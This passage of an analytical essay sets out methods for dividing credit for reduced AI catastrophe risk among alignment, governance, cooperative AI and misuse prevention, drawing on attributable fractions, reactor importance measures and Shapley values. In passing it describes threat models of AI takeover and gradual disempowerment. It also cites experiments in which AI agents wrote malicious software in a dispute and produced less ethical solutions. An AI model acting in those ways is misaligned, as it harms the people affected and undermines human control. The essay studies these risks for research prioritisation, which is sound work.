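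Better cooperation between agents ended most of these conflicts, but a manager would have prevented them by giving the whole job to one agent. Hammond and colleagues propose both kinds of remedy for more serious conflicts. Researchers could give agents ways to make credible promises or check one another's intentions. Regulators could restrict deployment or require automatic brakes like those that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. It seems reasonable to record "either suffices" if the agents' owners would all prefer peace. If the owners want to fight, cooperative agents can do much less, and keeping the agents out of the conflict may be the only remedy.

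These experiments don't prove that perfectly aligned agents would behave the same way, since agents that write malicious software to win a programming dispute are not well behaved. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reviews several studies of groups of agents and concedes that none established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. In another experiment, Anthropic set up teams of agents as a consultancy and a software team, and found that their solutions were more effective but less ethical than a single agent's. Perhaps better alignment of each agent would have fixed that too. But the driving example doesn't depend on bad behaviour, since either convention is safe if everyone follows it.

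### When both areas are needed

The last row of the running example resembles a concern raised by Shah and colleagues, who describe technical safety work as only half of the picture. They warn that without agreed standards, competition could lead developers to cut back on safety. A developer might know a safe method and still not use it if its rivals saved time and money by skipping it.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower catastrophe that alignment alone would not avert. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because these institutions depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI systems do nearly all the work, a state can fund itself by taxing AI companies and has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that keep humans in charge lose business to those that don't, and the winners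 use their wealth to influence politics and culture. Humanity could permanently lose its influence this way even if every AI system follows its instructions.

This argument supports not recording alignment as sufficient, but it doesn't settle what to record instead. Governance might be enough if states could require human control of important decisions and tax AI companies to support human workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that adopt them give up economic benefits and may fall behind. They also want stronger democratic institutions and AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests. Such delegates would need alignment, which suggests recording "both needed". But they also say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the outcome, so some of these futures may belong in the row for catastrophes that no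 area would avert.

The scenario is disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the account by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Someone who doubts the scenario can give it few points and still agree with others about which research would avert it.

Two separate threats can also make success in both research areas necessary. Suppose a misaligned system would take control in 2035 and, if it didn't, a user would cause a fatal pandemic with AI help in 2037. Success in alignment alone would delay the catastrophe by two years, and success in misuse prevention alone would change nothing. This future therefore belongs in the row for alignment and misuse prevention together.

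Futures in which both research areas are needed to avert catastrophe are rare if the threats are improbable and independent. Two independent threats of 10% each coincide in 1% of futures, so removing one lowers the total risk by 9 points and removing both lowers it by 19. Two independent threats of 50% each coincide in 25% of futures, so removing one lowers the risk by 25 points and removing both lowers it by 75. People who think catastrophe is likely should therefore expect many more futures in which both areas are needed.

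In the running example, the chance of a takeover is 4% and the chance of a pandemic is 2%. If the two threats are independent, both would occur in only 0.08% of futures, so the table can leave those futures out. The overlap would be larger if the threats shared a cause, such as a government that neglects both.

### What counts as success

Each entry in the table depends on what counts as success in a research area. Hammond and colleagues define alignment narrowly, as getting a system to act on the values and preferences of whoever it works for. They note that some writers also require an aligned system to do good. If alignment meant that AI never contributed to a catastrophe, success would avert every catastrophe in the table by definition, and the table would not show what alignment researchers can achieve.

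Großmann identifies a similar problem with judging alignment by its results. If people call a system misaligned whenever it contributes to harm, misalignment becomes an explanation for every failure. He suggests fixing the intended aims in advance, much as courts judge negligence by what someone could have known at the time. If an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2000, it might have done exactly what its developers wanted, even if transformers later caused a disaster. For the same reason, an averting table should define success as something people could check before they knew whether a catastrophe would follow.

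The table also depends on whose aims an aligned system follows. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that a system aligned with one group can help that group harm everybody else, whereas one aligned with the interests of all who matter morally would not. If alignment is defined in the second way, an aligned system would refuse to help cause a pandemic, so the fourth row would read "alignment or misuse prevention" and v({alignment}) would rise from 10 to 12. The row for the stolen model might not change, because thieves who have the weights can retrain it to serve their own aims.

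The definition of governance has even larger effects. In the running example, success means enforceable rules on safety, testing and security. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Großmann quotes it, wants all AI development to stop until researchers have solved alignment. Successful governance in that sense would also avert the takeover in the first row and the catastrophe in the last row, where companies ignore a safe method. Its value would rise from 11 to 18, even if existing models still let somebody make a pandemic. Two people who agree about every danger could therefore value governance differently because one means rules and the other means a ban.

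A very strict definition can make success impossible. Großmann cites mathematical results showing that no general procedure can certify that every possible AI system will stay aligned in every situation. He acknowledges that these worst-case results don't rule out success with a particular system under restricted conditions. He also warns that rare failures can add up. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about a thousand times in a billion. But most failures wouldn't be catastrophic, so "reliable enough to prevent this catastrophe" is a more useful standard than a guarantee. The running example treats success as all or nothing, although real research can partly succeed.

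### Choosing the baseline

The baseline in the running example assumes that no area succeeds, though people may still work on each one. If the baseline keeps the safeguards that companies already use, misuse prevention gets credit only for improvements on them. If it removes them, the starting risk of misuse is higher and misuse prevention gets more credit. Either choice can be reasonable, but it has to be the same for all areas. Otherwise one area gets credit for past achievements and another only for future ones.

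Ordinary forecasts of AI risk usually can't serve as the baseline, because a forecaster who expects governments to act or alignment researchers to find a solution has already subtracted some of the risk that this work would remove. Suppose that in the running example alignment has a 50% chance of success and the other areas are certain to fail. A well-informed forecaster would then estimate the risk at 15%, halfway between 20% if alignment fails and 10% if it succeeds. A 15% baseline would therefore already include the expected benefit of alignment, which the baseline is supposed to help measure.

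The Delphi survey avoids part of this problem by assuming business as usual, but that assumption doesn't specify whether alignment research succeeds. Another difficulty with the 2020 survey is that its definition of an AI catastrophe could include a nuclear war that an aligned AI would have prevented.

Changing the baseline can change an area's value even if every row of the table stays the same. If governance has already succeeded, only 9 of the 20 points remain: 4 from the takeover, 2 from the pandemic and 3 from the unused safe method. Success in alignment would then remove 7 points instead of 10, because governance has already averted the catastrophe from the race. Those 7 points are more than three quarters of the remaining risk, whereas the 10 were half of the original 20. A claim that alignment would remove "half the risk" or "most of the risk" is therefore hard to interpret without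 knowing what it assumes about governance.

### Research that raises another risk

So far, we have assumed that success in one area never makes a catastrophe more likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that this may be wrong for alignment. A powerful, obedient AI system could help a dictator take over the world, whereas he couldn't rely on one that ignores orders. Many current training techniques make a system follow its developers' wishes more closely, whatever those wishes are. Constitutional AI, for example, trains a model on feedback that an AI system gives according to written principles. Its developers acknowledged that it could also make harmful systems easier to train.

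Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think alignment must increase misuse, since researchers might give systems goals with built-in limits or align them with everybody's interests instead of one group's. But they consider it plausible that many current techniques make catastrophic misuse more likely. Ball and Hackemann give a related warning about censorship in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026). They still oppose halting alignment research, because systems without safeguards already harm people and would become more dangerous as they gained autonomy.

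Other areas can have similar side effects. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a government that taxes AI companies and shares the money among people who have lost their jobs. The payments protect citizens from poverty but make them dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes. In cooperative AI, Hammond and colleagues note that an agent able to make binding promises can also make binding threats.

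The existing patterns are enough if a new danger merely replaces an old one. Suppose a misaligned system would have taken control, and successful alignment would instead let a dictator seize permanent power. If good governance would have stopped the dictator, this future belongs in the row where alignment and governance are both needed.

An averting table lists only futures that end in catastrophe at the baseline, so it leaves out futures that would have gone well without the research but go badly because of it. Suppose that in 2 of every 100 futures, AI systems are reliable enough for a coup only if alignment succeeds, and a dictator then uses them to seize power unless governance also succeeds. These futures don't add to the 20% baseline risk, but they lower v({alignment}) from 10 to 8, while v({alignment, governance}) stays at 18. The table needs a separate row for them, with −2 points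 for any set of areas that includes alignment but not governance. The running example has no such row, so it may give alignment too much credit.

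## Measuring one area at a time

The averting table shows how much risk any combination of areas would remove, but people who rank research areas want one number for each area. At least three simple methods produce such a number. In the running example, they give different answers about which area comes first and whether cooperative AI matters at all.

### Three measures on the running example

An area's involvement is the total probability of the world types whose catastrophe it could help avert, whether alone, as one of two alternatives, or only together with another area. Alignment appears in the rows for the takeover, the race and the unused safe method, so its involvement is 4 + 6 + 3 = 13 points. Governance appears in four rows, for 6 + 3 + 2 + 3 = 14 points. Cooperative AI appears only in the row for the conflict, for 3 points, and misuse prevention appears in the rows for the pandemic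 and the stolen model, for 2 + 2 = 4 points.

An area's first-in contribution is the risk it removes if it alone succeeds. In the averting table, this is 10 points for alignment and 11 for governance. Each figure is 3 points below the area's involvement because both areas must succeed to avert the scenario with the unused safe method. Cooperative AI and misuse prevention keep their 3 and 4 points because neither depends on another area's success.

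An area's last-in contribution is the further risk it removes if all the other areas have already succeeded:

last-in contribution = v(all four areas) − v(the other three areas)

Alignment adds 7 points when the other three areas have already succeeded. It adds the same amount when only governance has succeeded, because cooperative AI and misuse prevention avert none of the catastrophes that alignment could. Governance adds 3 points when it comes last, because the only catastrophe left is the one in which a safe method goes unused. Cooperative AI adds nothing when it comes last, because governance has already averted the conflict. Misuse prevention adds 2 points by averting the pandemic.

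| | Alignment | Governance | Cooperative AI | Misuse prevention | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involvement | 13 | 14 | 3 | 4 | 34 |
| First-in | 10 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 28 |
| Last-in | 7 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 12 |

The total risk is 20 points, and none of the three sums comes to 20. The reason is that each measure counts some world types twice or not at all:

| World types | Points | Involvement | First-in | Last-in |
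|---|---|---|---|---|
| One area averts it (takeover, pandemic) | 6 | Once | Once | Once |
| Either suffices (race, conflict, stolen model) | 11 | Twice | Twice | Never |
| Both needed (unused safe method) | 3 | Twice | Never | Twice |

Involvement therefore exceeds the total by 11 + 3 = 14 points. Adding the first-in contributions counts the 11 points twice and leaves out the 3, which gives 20 + 11 − 3 = 28. Adding the last-in contributions leaves out the 11 points and counts the 3 twice, which gives 20 − 11 + 3 = 12.

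Governance leads on involvement and on first-in contribution because it bears on more of the table than any other area, but it is never the only area in a row. Of its 14 points, 11 are in rows where another area would have been enough: alignment in the race, cooperative AI in the conflict, and misuse prevention for the stolen model. Governance is a backup for those three areas, so it is very valuable if they fail but much less so if they succeed. Alignment has fewer points, but 4 of them are for a takeover that only alignment would avert, so it keeps more of its value if other areas succeed.

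Two people could therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether governance deserves 11 points or 3, because they assume different outcomes in the other areas. Governance removes 11 points if the technical work has failed, 8 if only alignment has succeeded, and 3 if all three other areas have succeeded.

Involvement ignores whether either area alone would suffice or both are needed. If averting the catastrophe from the race required both alignment and governance to succeed, the involvement figures would stay at 13, 14, 3 and 4. But alignment's first-in contribution would fall from 10 to 4 and governance's from 11 to 5. Their last-in contributions would rise to 13 and 9 respectively, making alignment's more than three times its first-in contribution.

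### Attributable fractions in epidemiology

The population attributable fraction, a long-standing measure in epidemiology, has the same problem. It is the share of all cases of a disease that would disappear if nobody had a certain exposure, such as smoking. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, an article about shift work, states that this assumes the exposure causes the disease. The calculation leaves all other exposures unchanged, so the fraction is a first-in contribution expressed as a share of the total.

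The usual formula dates from 1953 and bears the name of Levin, who first described it. As *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys* explains, Levin's idea was to separate the cases one would expect anyway from the excess among exposed people. Let p be the share of the population with the exposure, and let RR be the relative risk, meaning the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among everyone else. If unexposed people have a risk of r, the average risk in the whole population is

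r(1 − p) + r × RR × p = r[1 + p(RR − 1)]

Without the exposure, the average would be r. The excess is therefore r × p(RR − 1), and dividing it by the average risk gives Levin's formula:

attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / [1 + p(RR − 1)]

Attributable fractions for different exposures can add up to more than 100%, because some people fall ill only when several exposures combine. Removing any one of those exposures would have kept them healthy, so the same patient counts towards the fraction for each one.

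Imagine 40,000 workers in four equal groups. One group inhales a dust, another inhales a solvent, a third inhales both, and the last inhales neither. Of the 10,000 who inhale both, 170 fall ill. In each of the other groups 10 do, so there are 200 cases in all. Among the 20,000 workers who inhale the dust there are 180 cases, compared with 20 among the 20,000 who don't, so the relative risk is 9. Half the workers inhale the dust, so p is 0.5, and Levin's formula gives

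0.5 × 8 / (1 + 0.5 × 8) = 4 / 5 = 80%

The figures for the solvent are identical, so its fraction is also 80%, and the two add up to 160%. Yet removing both the dust and the solvent would prevent only 160 of the 200 cases, the same 80% as removing either one. In the averting table's terms, all 160 are "either suffices" cases.

Some researchers combine the fractions by multiplication instead of adding them. *Influence of analytic methods, data sources, and repeated measurements on the population attributable fraction of lifestyle risk factors*, a 2023 study of breast cancer after menopause, does this with the formula

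combined fraction = 1 − (1 − first fraction) × (1 − second fraction) × …

The result can never exceed 100%, but it is correct only if the exposures and their effects are independent. For the dust and the solvent, it is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%, but the true figure is 80%. The 96% would have been correct if each substance had multiplied a worker's risk by nine whether or not the worker also inhaled the other. Two fractions of 80% are therefore compatible with a combined fraction of either 80% or 96%, and only data on people with both exposures can show which is correct.

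The breast cancer study also uses a more direct method. It compares the rate of cancer in the whole group with the rate among women who are at the best level for every risk factor. Among the workers, the overall rate is 50 cases per 10,000 and the rate for those who inhale neither substance is 10 per 10,000, which gives the correct answer of (50 − 10) / 50 = 80%. Nobody can make this comparison for AI catastrophes, because there is no group of worlds in which every research area has succeeded, so the entries in an averting table have to come from judgement.

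Levin's formula is also reliable only when there is no confounding, that is, when exposed people don't differ from others in some other way that affects their risk. If the workers who inhale dust also smoke more, the formula will attribute some of the harm from smoking to the dust.

Epidemiologists use attributable fractions both to judge how important a risk factor is and to choose which factors to target, according to *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction in the presence of confounding* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024). But an important risk factor can be a poor target. The solvent is plainly important because it contributes to 80% of the cases, yet if the factory is already getting rid of the dust, a campaign against the solvent won't prevent any more cases.

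### Importance measures for nuclear reactors

Reactor safety engineers use separate measures of a component's importance for different purposes. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), distinguished between a feature's importance for reducing risk further and its importance for keeping risk at its present level. Improving a pump that almost never fails may reduce risk very little, but the plant could become very dangerous if somebody stopped maintaining the pump.

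Call the present risk R. Let R⁻ be the risk if the component could never fail, and R⁺ the risk if it had certainly failed. Three common measures are then:

- Risk reduction worth is R / R⁻, the factor by which risk would fall if the component were perfect.
- Risk achievement worth is R⁺ / R, the factor by which risk would rise if the component were out of action.
- Fussell–Vesely importance is the share of the present risk that comes from combinations of failures that include the component.

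A hypothetical plant shows how far they can differ. The plant overheats if a valve fails, or if the main pump and the backup pump both fail. The failures are independent, with probabilities of 1 in 1,000 for the valve, 1 in 10 for the main pump and 1 in 100 for the backup pump. The chance that both pumps fail is therefore 1 in 1,000, the same as for the valve, and the total risk of overheating is about 0.2%.

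| Component | Chance of failure | Fussell–Vesely importance | Risk reduction worth | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve | 0.1% | 50% | 2 | 500 |
| Backup pump | 1% | 50% | 2 | 50 |
| Main pump | 10% | 50% | 2 | 5.5 |

Making any one component perfect would halve the risk, so an engineer who can perfect only one has no reason to prefer any of them. But an engineer deciding where to focus inspections should inspect the valve most often, because overheating is certain once it fails. The Fussell–Vesely figures add up to 150% because futures in which both pumps fail are counted once for each pump.

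Vesely and Davis (1985), in *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application*, suggested using measures of both kinds to set priorities for refitting and inspecting plants. According to the NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, engineers in practice mostly use Fussell–Vesely importance together with risk achievement worth. They sort equipment into categories by importance, with an expert panel having the final say, and then decide which categories need special treatment. They don't calculate how much that treatment would change the risk of damage to the reactor core. This is a sensible use of a rough ranking, and a more modest one than deciding how much money each component deserves.

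The measures for research areas correspond closely to these. If we treat each area as a component that has failed at the baseline, Fussell–Vesely importance is involvement divided by the total risk, which for alignment is 13 / 20, or 65%. Risk reduction worth corresponds to the first-in contribution. Success in alignment alone would cut the risk by 50%, from 20 points to 10, so its worth is 2. The two measures don't match here because every area has failed at the baseline. When failures are rare, a Fussell–Vesely importance of 50% is nearly equivalent to a risk reduction worth of 2, and engineers often treat them as the same finding. The gap between alignment's 65% and 50% is the 3 points for the unused safe method.

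Risk achievement worth cannot distinguish between the areas at this baseline. No area has succeeded, so none can increase the risk by failing, and every area scores 1. The nearest equivalent is the last-in contribution, which starts from a world where all four areas have succeeded and measures how much the risk rises if one of those successes is removed.

Comparisons of research areas tend to omit the risk that existing work already prevents. If companies' present safeguards against misuse work well, the remaining risk from misuse is small, and further research can remove only a little. That doesn't mean the companies could safely drop the safeguards. Someone who ranks areas only by how much risk is left to remove will give a low rank to whichever area has been most successful.

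### Catastrophes that happen in stages

Double counting is worst when a catastrophe has to pass through several stages, because blocking any one of them is enough to stop it. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the path to extinction into three stages. An event must first become a catastrophe, then grow into a global catastrophe, and finally kill everyone or prevent the survivors from ever recovering. The paper calls the defences against these stages prevention, response and resilience. If terrorists plan to release an engineered virus, for example, police might catch them beforehand, doctors might contain the outbreak, or people in isolated places might survive and rebuild.

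The probability of extinction is the product of three probabilities:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the event becomes a catastrophe, g is the chance that a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. If they are 20%, 50% and 10%, then p is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1%.

A perfect defence at any stage would remove the whole risk, so prevention, response and resilience each have a first-in contribution of 1 point. These contributions add up to 3 points, although the whole risk is only 1 point. Their last-in contributions are all zero, because the other two perfect defences would already have removed the risk.

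The contrast is smaller, but still present, when research only partly succeeds. Halving any one of the three probabilities halves p, so each improvement on its own reduces p by 0.5 percentage points. Halving all three reduces p to 0.125%, a total reduction of 0.875 points, whereas the three separate reductions add up to 1.5 points. Whichever improvement comes last reduces p by only 0.125 points.

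Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors conclude that people should compare relative rather than absolute changes in c, g and e. With the numbers above, cutting c by ten percentage points lowers p by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.5 percentage points. The same cut to g lowers p by only 0.2 points, and the same cut to e removes the risk entirely. It is better to ask how many times one could halve each probability with the available money.

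The first-in contribution measures what success in an area would be worth, so an area can score highly even if it has almost no chance of succeeding. If a large asteroid strike causes a catastrophe, for example, the catastrophe will almost certainly be global. A perfect response at that stage would remove the whole risk on paper, just as deflecting the asteroid would, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues doubt that much can be done by then. They would spend the money on deflection and secure food supplies instead.

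The model assumes that work on one stage does not affect the others, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge may be false. Travel restrictions during a pandemic slow its spread, but they may also slow research on a treatment. Some conditions, such as bad global governance, can weaken prevention, response and resilience all at once. If better governance halved c, g and e, it would remove 0.875 of the 1 point, whereas halving only one of them would remove 0.5. This reason to improve governance is easy to miss when threats are listed separately.

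### Threats that compete to be the one that kills us

The opposite problem arises when several threats could each cause a catastrophe. Suppose two independent threats have probabilities of 10% and 90%. Humanity escapes both with a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, so the total risk is 91%. Removing the smaller threat lowers the total risk by 1 point, to 90%, while removing the larger one lowers it by 81 points, to 10%. Removing the larger threat therefore reduces the total risk 81 times as much, although that threat is only nine times as likely.

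An averting table for the two threats explains the difference:

| Which threats would strike | Points | What would avert catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Only the smaller | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 | Removing the smaller |
| Only the larger | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 | Removing the larger |
| Both | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 | Removing both |
| Total | 91 | |

Removing one threat does nothing in the 9 futures where the other would strike anyway. The first-in contributions are therefore 1 and 81, which add up to 82 and fall short of the total by 9. The last-in contributions are 10 and 90, which exceed the total by 9. The choice of measure makes a tenfold difference for the smaller threat, since work on it does little until someone has dealt with the larger one.

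This makes it harder to interpret a definition in *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book about existential risk. As *A critique of The Precipice* quotes it, the importance of a problem is the value of solving it, which for an existential risk is usually "the amount it contributes to total" risk. The smaller threat in the example could be counted as contributing 10 points, which is its own probability, or 1 point, which is how much the total would fall if it were solved. As long as the other threat remains unsolved, the value of solving the smaller one is only 1 point.

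For two independent risks a and b, removing a lowers the total by a(1 − b), and removing b lowers it by b(1 − a). The ratio of these is

a(1 − b) / b(1 − a) = [a / (1 − a)] / [b / (1 − b)]

This is the ratio of the two risks' odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 90% risk has odds of 9 and a 10% risk has odds of 1/9, so the ratio is the factor of 81.

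Odds and probabilities are almost the same when risks are small, so the effect is modest when humanity is likely to survive each threat. Elga notes that Ord also makes this point in Appendix D of *The Precipice*.

One large risk is enough to change the ratio, though usually not the decision. *A critique of The Precipice* compares a 1 in 6 risk from AI with a 1 in 100,000 risk from asteroids, and takes the ratio of probabilities, roughly 17,000, as the relative value of eliminating them. If the two risks are independent, the relative value is the ratio of odds, which is 20,000, but nobody would change their priorities over that difference. The effect matters much more to people who think AI is likely to cause a catastrophe in several unrelated ways. They have more reason than optimists to care whether the other areas are also making progress.

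### What the measures are good for

Involvement is useful at the start of an analysis, when a funder can use it to decide whom to consult about each danger and to set an upper limit on an area's value. Governance bears on 14 points of risk in the running example, so it can't remove more than 14, regardless of progress in the other areas. But involvement doesn't measure the effect of any decision, and it probably overstates the value of broad areas, because it is easy to add governance to another row.

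The first-in contribution is the right measure for someone who expects the other areas to fail, or who is considering the first serious investment in a neglected field. It also suits a pessimist who wants to know which single success would help most. In the running example, success in governance would help most, though by only 1 point.

Someone who expects the other areas to succeed should use the last-in contribution, which counts only the risk that no other area would remove. Alignment and misuse prevention matter by this measure because no other area can prevent the takeover or the pandemic. However, a low last-in contribution is a poor reason to close down an area. Cooperative AI scores zero only because the measure assumes that governance has already averted the conflict. If a funder abandoned cooperative AI because of that score and governance then failed, 3 points of risk would remain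 that cooperative AI could have removed.

Most people expect each area to have some chance of success between zero and one, so neither assumption describes their situation. It is tempting to keep one of the measures anyway and rescale the results so that they add up to 100%:

| | Alignment | Governance | Cooperative AI | Misuse prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involvement | 38% | 41% | 9% | 12% |
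| First-in | 36% | 39% | 11% | 14% |
| Last-in | 58% | 25% | 0% | 17% |

Rescaling the figures into shares of a whole doesn't resolve the disagreement, since governance still gets 39% under one measure and 25% under the other. It also loses the original meaning of the numbers. Before rescaling, governance's 11 points were the risk it would remove alone. Its 39% share of the 20 points is 7.9 points, which is neither the risk it would remove alone nor the further risk it would remove if added last.

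Rescaled shares also give the wrong answer for groups of areas. Alignment and governance together have 75% of the first-in total, which suggests that success in both would remove 15 of the 20 points, but the averting table gives 18. The rescaled involvement and last-in figures suggest about 16 and 17. All three are too low because rescaling multiplies every area's figure by the same factor, although the overlaps are concentrated in particular rows.

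For the same reason, an area's share can change even when nothing about the area has changed. Suppose new evidence shows that alignment would have averted the race but rules would not. Governance's first-in contribution falls from 11 to 5, and the sum falls from 28 to 22. Misuse prevention still removes 4 points, but its share rises from 14% to 18%. A funder who followed the shares would give more to misuse prevention because of a discovery about alignment and governance.

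Last-in contributions can't always be rescaled to sum to 100%. In the three-stage model, each perfect defence has a last-in contribution of zero, so no multiplier can raise the total to 100%. Getting shares that add up to 100% requires a rule for dividing the credit in each overlapping row, such as the Shapley value.

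## Dividing the total so that the shares add up

One way to get shares that sum to the total is to imagine the four research areas succeeding one after another, and to credit each with the risk it removes at its turn. If alignment succeeds first, followed by governance, cooperative AI and misuse prevention, they get 10, 8, 0 and 2 points respectively. In the reverse order, misuse prevention gets 4 points, cooperative AI 3, governance 6 and alignment 7. The credits add up to 20 in any order. But the choice of order is arbitrary, and alignment gets 3 more points if it goes first than if it goes last.

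The Shapley value avoids this choice by averaging each area's contribution over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s for games in which players gain by forming coalitions. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as the amount a player can expect to add to a coalition that forms at random. Here the players are research areas, and the worth of a coalition S is v(S), the risk removed if the areas in S succeed.

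### Averaging over the orders

Sempere gives an example with two players. The government of an Indian state spends $60 million and vaccinates 30% of the population. A charity then sends people reminders, which raises the figure to 35%. If the government comes first, it gets credit for 30 percentage points and the charity for 5. If the charity comes first, its reminders achieve nothing because there are no clinics, so the government gets all 35. Averaging the two orders gives the government 32.5 points and the charity 2.5.

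Four research areas have 24 possible orders. The next table shows how much governance adds in each order, depending on which areas have already succeeded.

| Already succeeded | Governance adds | Number of orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 6 |
| Alignment | 8 | 2 |
| Cooperative AI | 8 | 2 |
| Misuse prevention | 9 | 2 |
| Alignment and cooperative AI | 5 | 2 |
| Alignment and misuse prevention | 6 | 2 |
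| Cooperative AI and misuse prevention | 6 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 6 |

Multiplying each contribution by its number of orders and adding up gives 168. Dividing by 24 gives governance a Shapley value of 7 points.

The general formula, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives it, does the same calculation for any number of areas n:

value of area i = sum, over all sets S that contain i, of [(|S| − 1)! × (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

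|S| is the number of areas in S, and the exclamation mark means a factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. The fraction is the share of orders in which the other members of S all come before area i and the remaining areas come after it. For governance and the set {alignment, governance}, the fraction is 1! × 2! / 4! = 2/24, which matches the two orders in the table.

The other three areas are easier because each overlaps only with governance. Alignment adds 10 points in half of the orders, where it comes before governance, and 7 in the other half, so its value is 8.5. Misuse prevention adds 4 or 2, for a value of 3, and cooperative AI adds 3 or 0, for a value of 1.5. The four values add up to 8.5 + 7 + 3 + 1.5 = 20.

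Each value is exactly halfway between the area's first-in and last-in contributions because no row of the averting table involves more than two areas. If each of three areas could avert a catastrophe worth 6 points on its own, each would have a first-in contribution of 6 and a last-in contribution of 0, but a Shapley value of 2 rather than 3.

### Four conditions and what they mean for research areas

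Many other rules produce shares that add up to the total. The main argument for Shapley's rule is that no other rule meets four conditions together.

The first, efficiency, requires the shares to sum to the risk that all the areas remove together. In the running example, that is the full 20 points. If the table had another 5 points of risk from catastrophes that no area could avert, no area would get credit for them.

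Symmetry requires equal shares for two areas that add the same amount to every set of other areas, so Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for calculus. An area's budget and headcount don't affect its share. If governance and cooperative AI could each have averted a conflict, they share the credit equally even if one cost ten times as much.

The null player condition gives no credit to an area that never removes any risk, whichever other areas have succeeded. Adding irrelevant research to the list therefore can't dilute the other areas' shares. This condition doesn't follow from the other three, although Sempere suggests it does. A rule that always divided the total equally among the four areas would satisfy the other three conditions but still give 5 points to an area that did nothing.

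Additivity means that separate analyses can be combined by adding their results. If one team calculates shares for the two misuse rows and another does so for the remaining four, each research area's two shares must add up to its share for the whole table.

The case where a safe method goes unused helps show why these conditions leave only one possible rule. Alignment and governance are both needed in this case. The other two areas are null players and get nothing. Efficiency requires alignment and governance to share all 3 points, and symmetry gives them 1.5 each.

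The race takes one more step because either area is enough on its own. Its 6 points equal 6 for alignment alone, plus 6 for governance alone, minus 6 that count only when both succeed. By additivity, alignment gets the first 6 minus half of the last 6, so its share is 6 − 3 = 3. Any v can be written as sums and differences of pieces like these, each of which counts only when every area in it succeeds. The conditions determine the shares of each piece, and therefore of the whole.

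Additivity is convenient but isn't obviously a principle of fairness. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, replaces both additivity and the null player condition with monotonicity, which requires that an area's share not fall if its contribution to every set stays the same or rises. Monotonicity, efficiency and symmetry together lead to the same formula.

Monotonicity makes an area's share depend only on that area's own contributions. Rescaled first-in contributions lack this property, which is why misuse prevention's share rose when new evidence showed that rules would not have averted the race. With Shapley values, the same evidence moves 3 points from governance to alignment and leaves misuse prevention at 3 points.

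### Splitting each row equally

For the running example there is a shortcut that avoids the 24 orders. Divide the points of each world type equally among the areas in its row, then add up the columns:

| World type | Alignment | Governance | Cooperative AI | Misuse prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover (4) | 4 | | | |
| Race (6) | 3 | 3 | | |
| Conflict (3) | | 1.5 | 1.5 | |
| Pandemic (2) | | | | 2 |
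| Stolen model (2) | | 1 | | 1 |
| Unused safe method (3) | 1.5 | 1.5 | | |
| Total (20) | 8.5 | 7 | 1.5 | 3 |

By additivity, we can treat each row separately, and within a row the areas are interchangeable. If either area suffices, whichever comes first gets all the points, and if both are needed, whichever comes last gets them. Each area is equally likely to come first or last, so they split the points equally in both cases.

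The equal-split shortcut fails when the areas in a row have different roles. Suppose competing developers would adopt a safe method if either the law required it or cooperative AI research gave them a way to make binding promises to one another. Averting this catastrophe then takes alignment plus either governance or cooperative AI. If the row is worth 6 points, alignment's Shapley value is 4, because it completes the combination in four of the six possible orders, all those where it doesn't come first. Governance completes it only when it comes after alignment and before cooperative AI, which is one order in six, so it gets 1 point. Cooperative AI likewise gets 1. An equal split would give each area 2.

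Sempere finds the same pattern in hiring. An organisation creates a job worth 100 units of good, and two equally qualified people who would otherwise be idle apply for it. The organisation's share is 66.7 and each applicant's is 16.7. Shapley obtains the same proportions for one trader with a right-hand glove and two with left-hand gloves, when only a pair is worth anything. In a competitive market, the spare left-hand glove would push the price of left-hand gloves to zero. Their owners still receive a positive share under the Shapley value, because either could have completed the pair.

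### The same share for opposite situations

Equal shares can conceal what a funder most needs to know. In the race, alignment and governance get equal credit because either would have averted the catastrophe. With the unused safe method, they get equal credit because neither could have averted it alone. The value of further success is completely different in these two situations:

| | Race (either suffices) | Unused safe method (both needed) |
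|---|---|---|
| Each area's share | 3 | 1.5 |
| Risk alignment removes if governance has failed | 6 | 0 |
| Risk alignment removes if governance has succeeded | 0 | 3 |

If the race had needed both areas, all four Shapley values would be the same as before, even though the first-in and last-in contributions would change a lot. Someone who saw only the shares couldn't tell whether to concentrate on one of the two areas or make sure both succeed.

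The shares also do not show what a smaller group of areas would achieve. The shares of alignment and governance add up to 15.5 points. Together, these two areas remove 18 points if only they succeed, and 13 if cooperative AI and misuse prevention have already succeeded. The 15.5 is the average of those two figures, and no actual plan would remove that amount.

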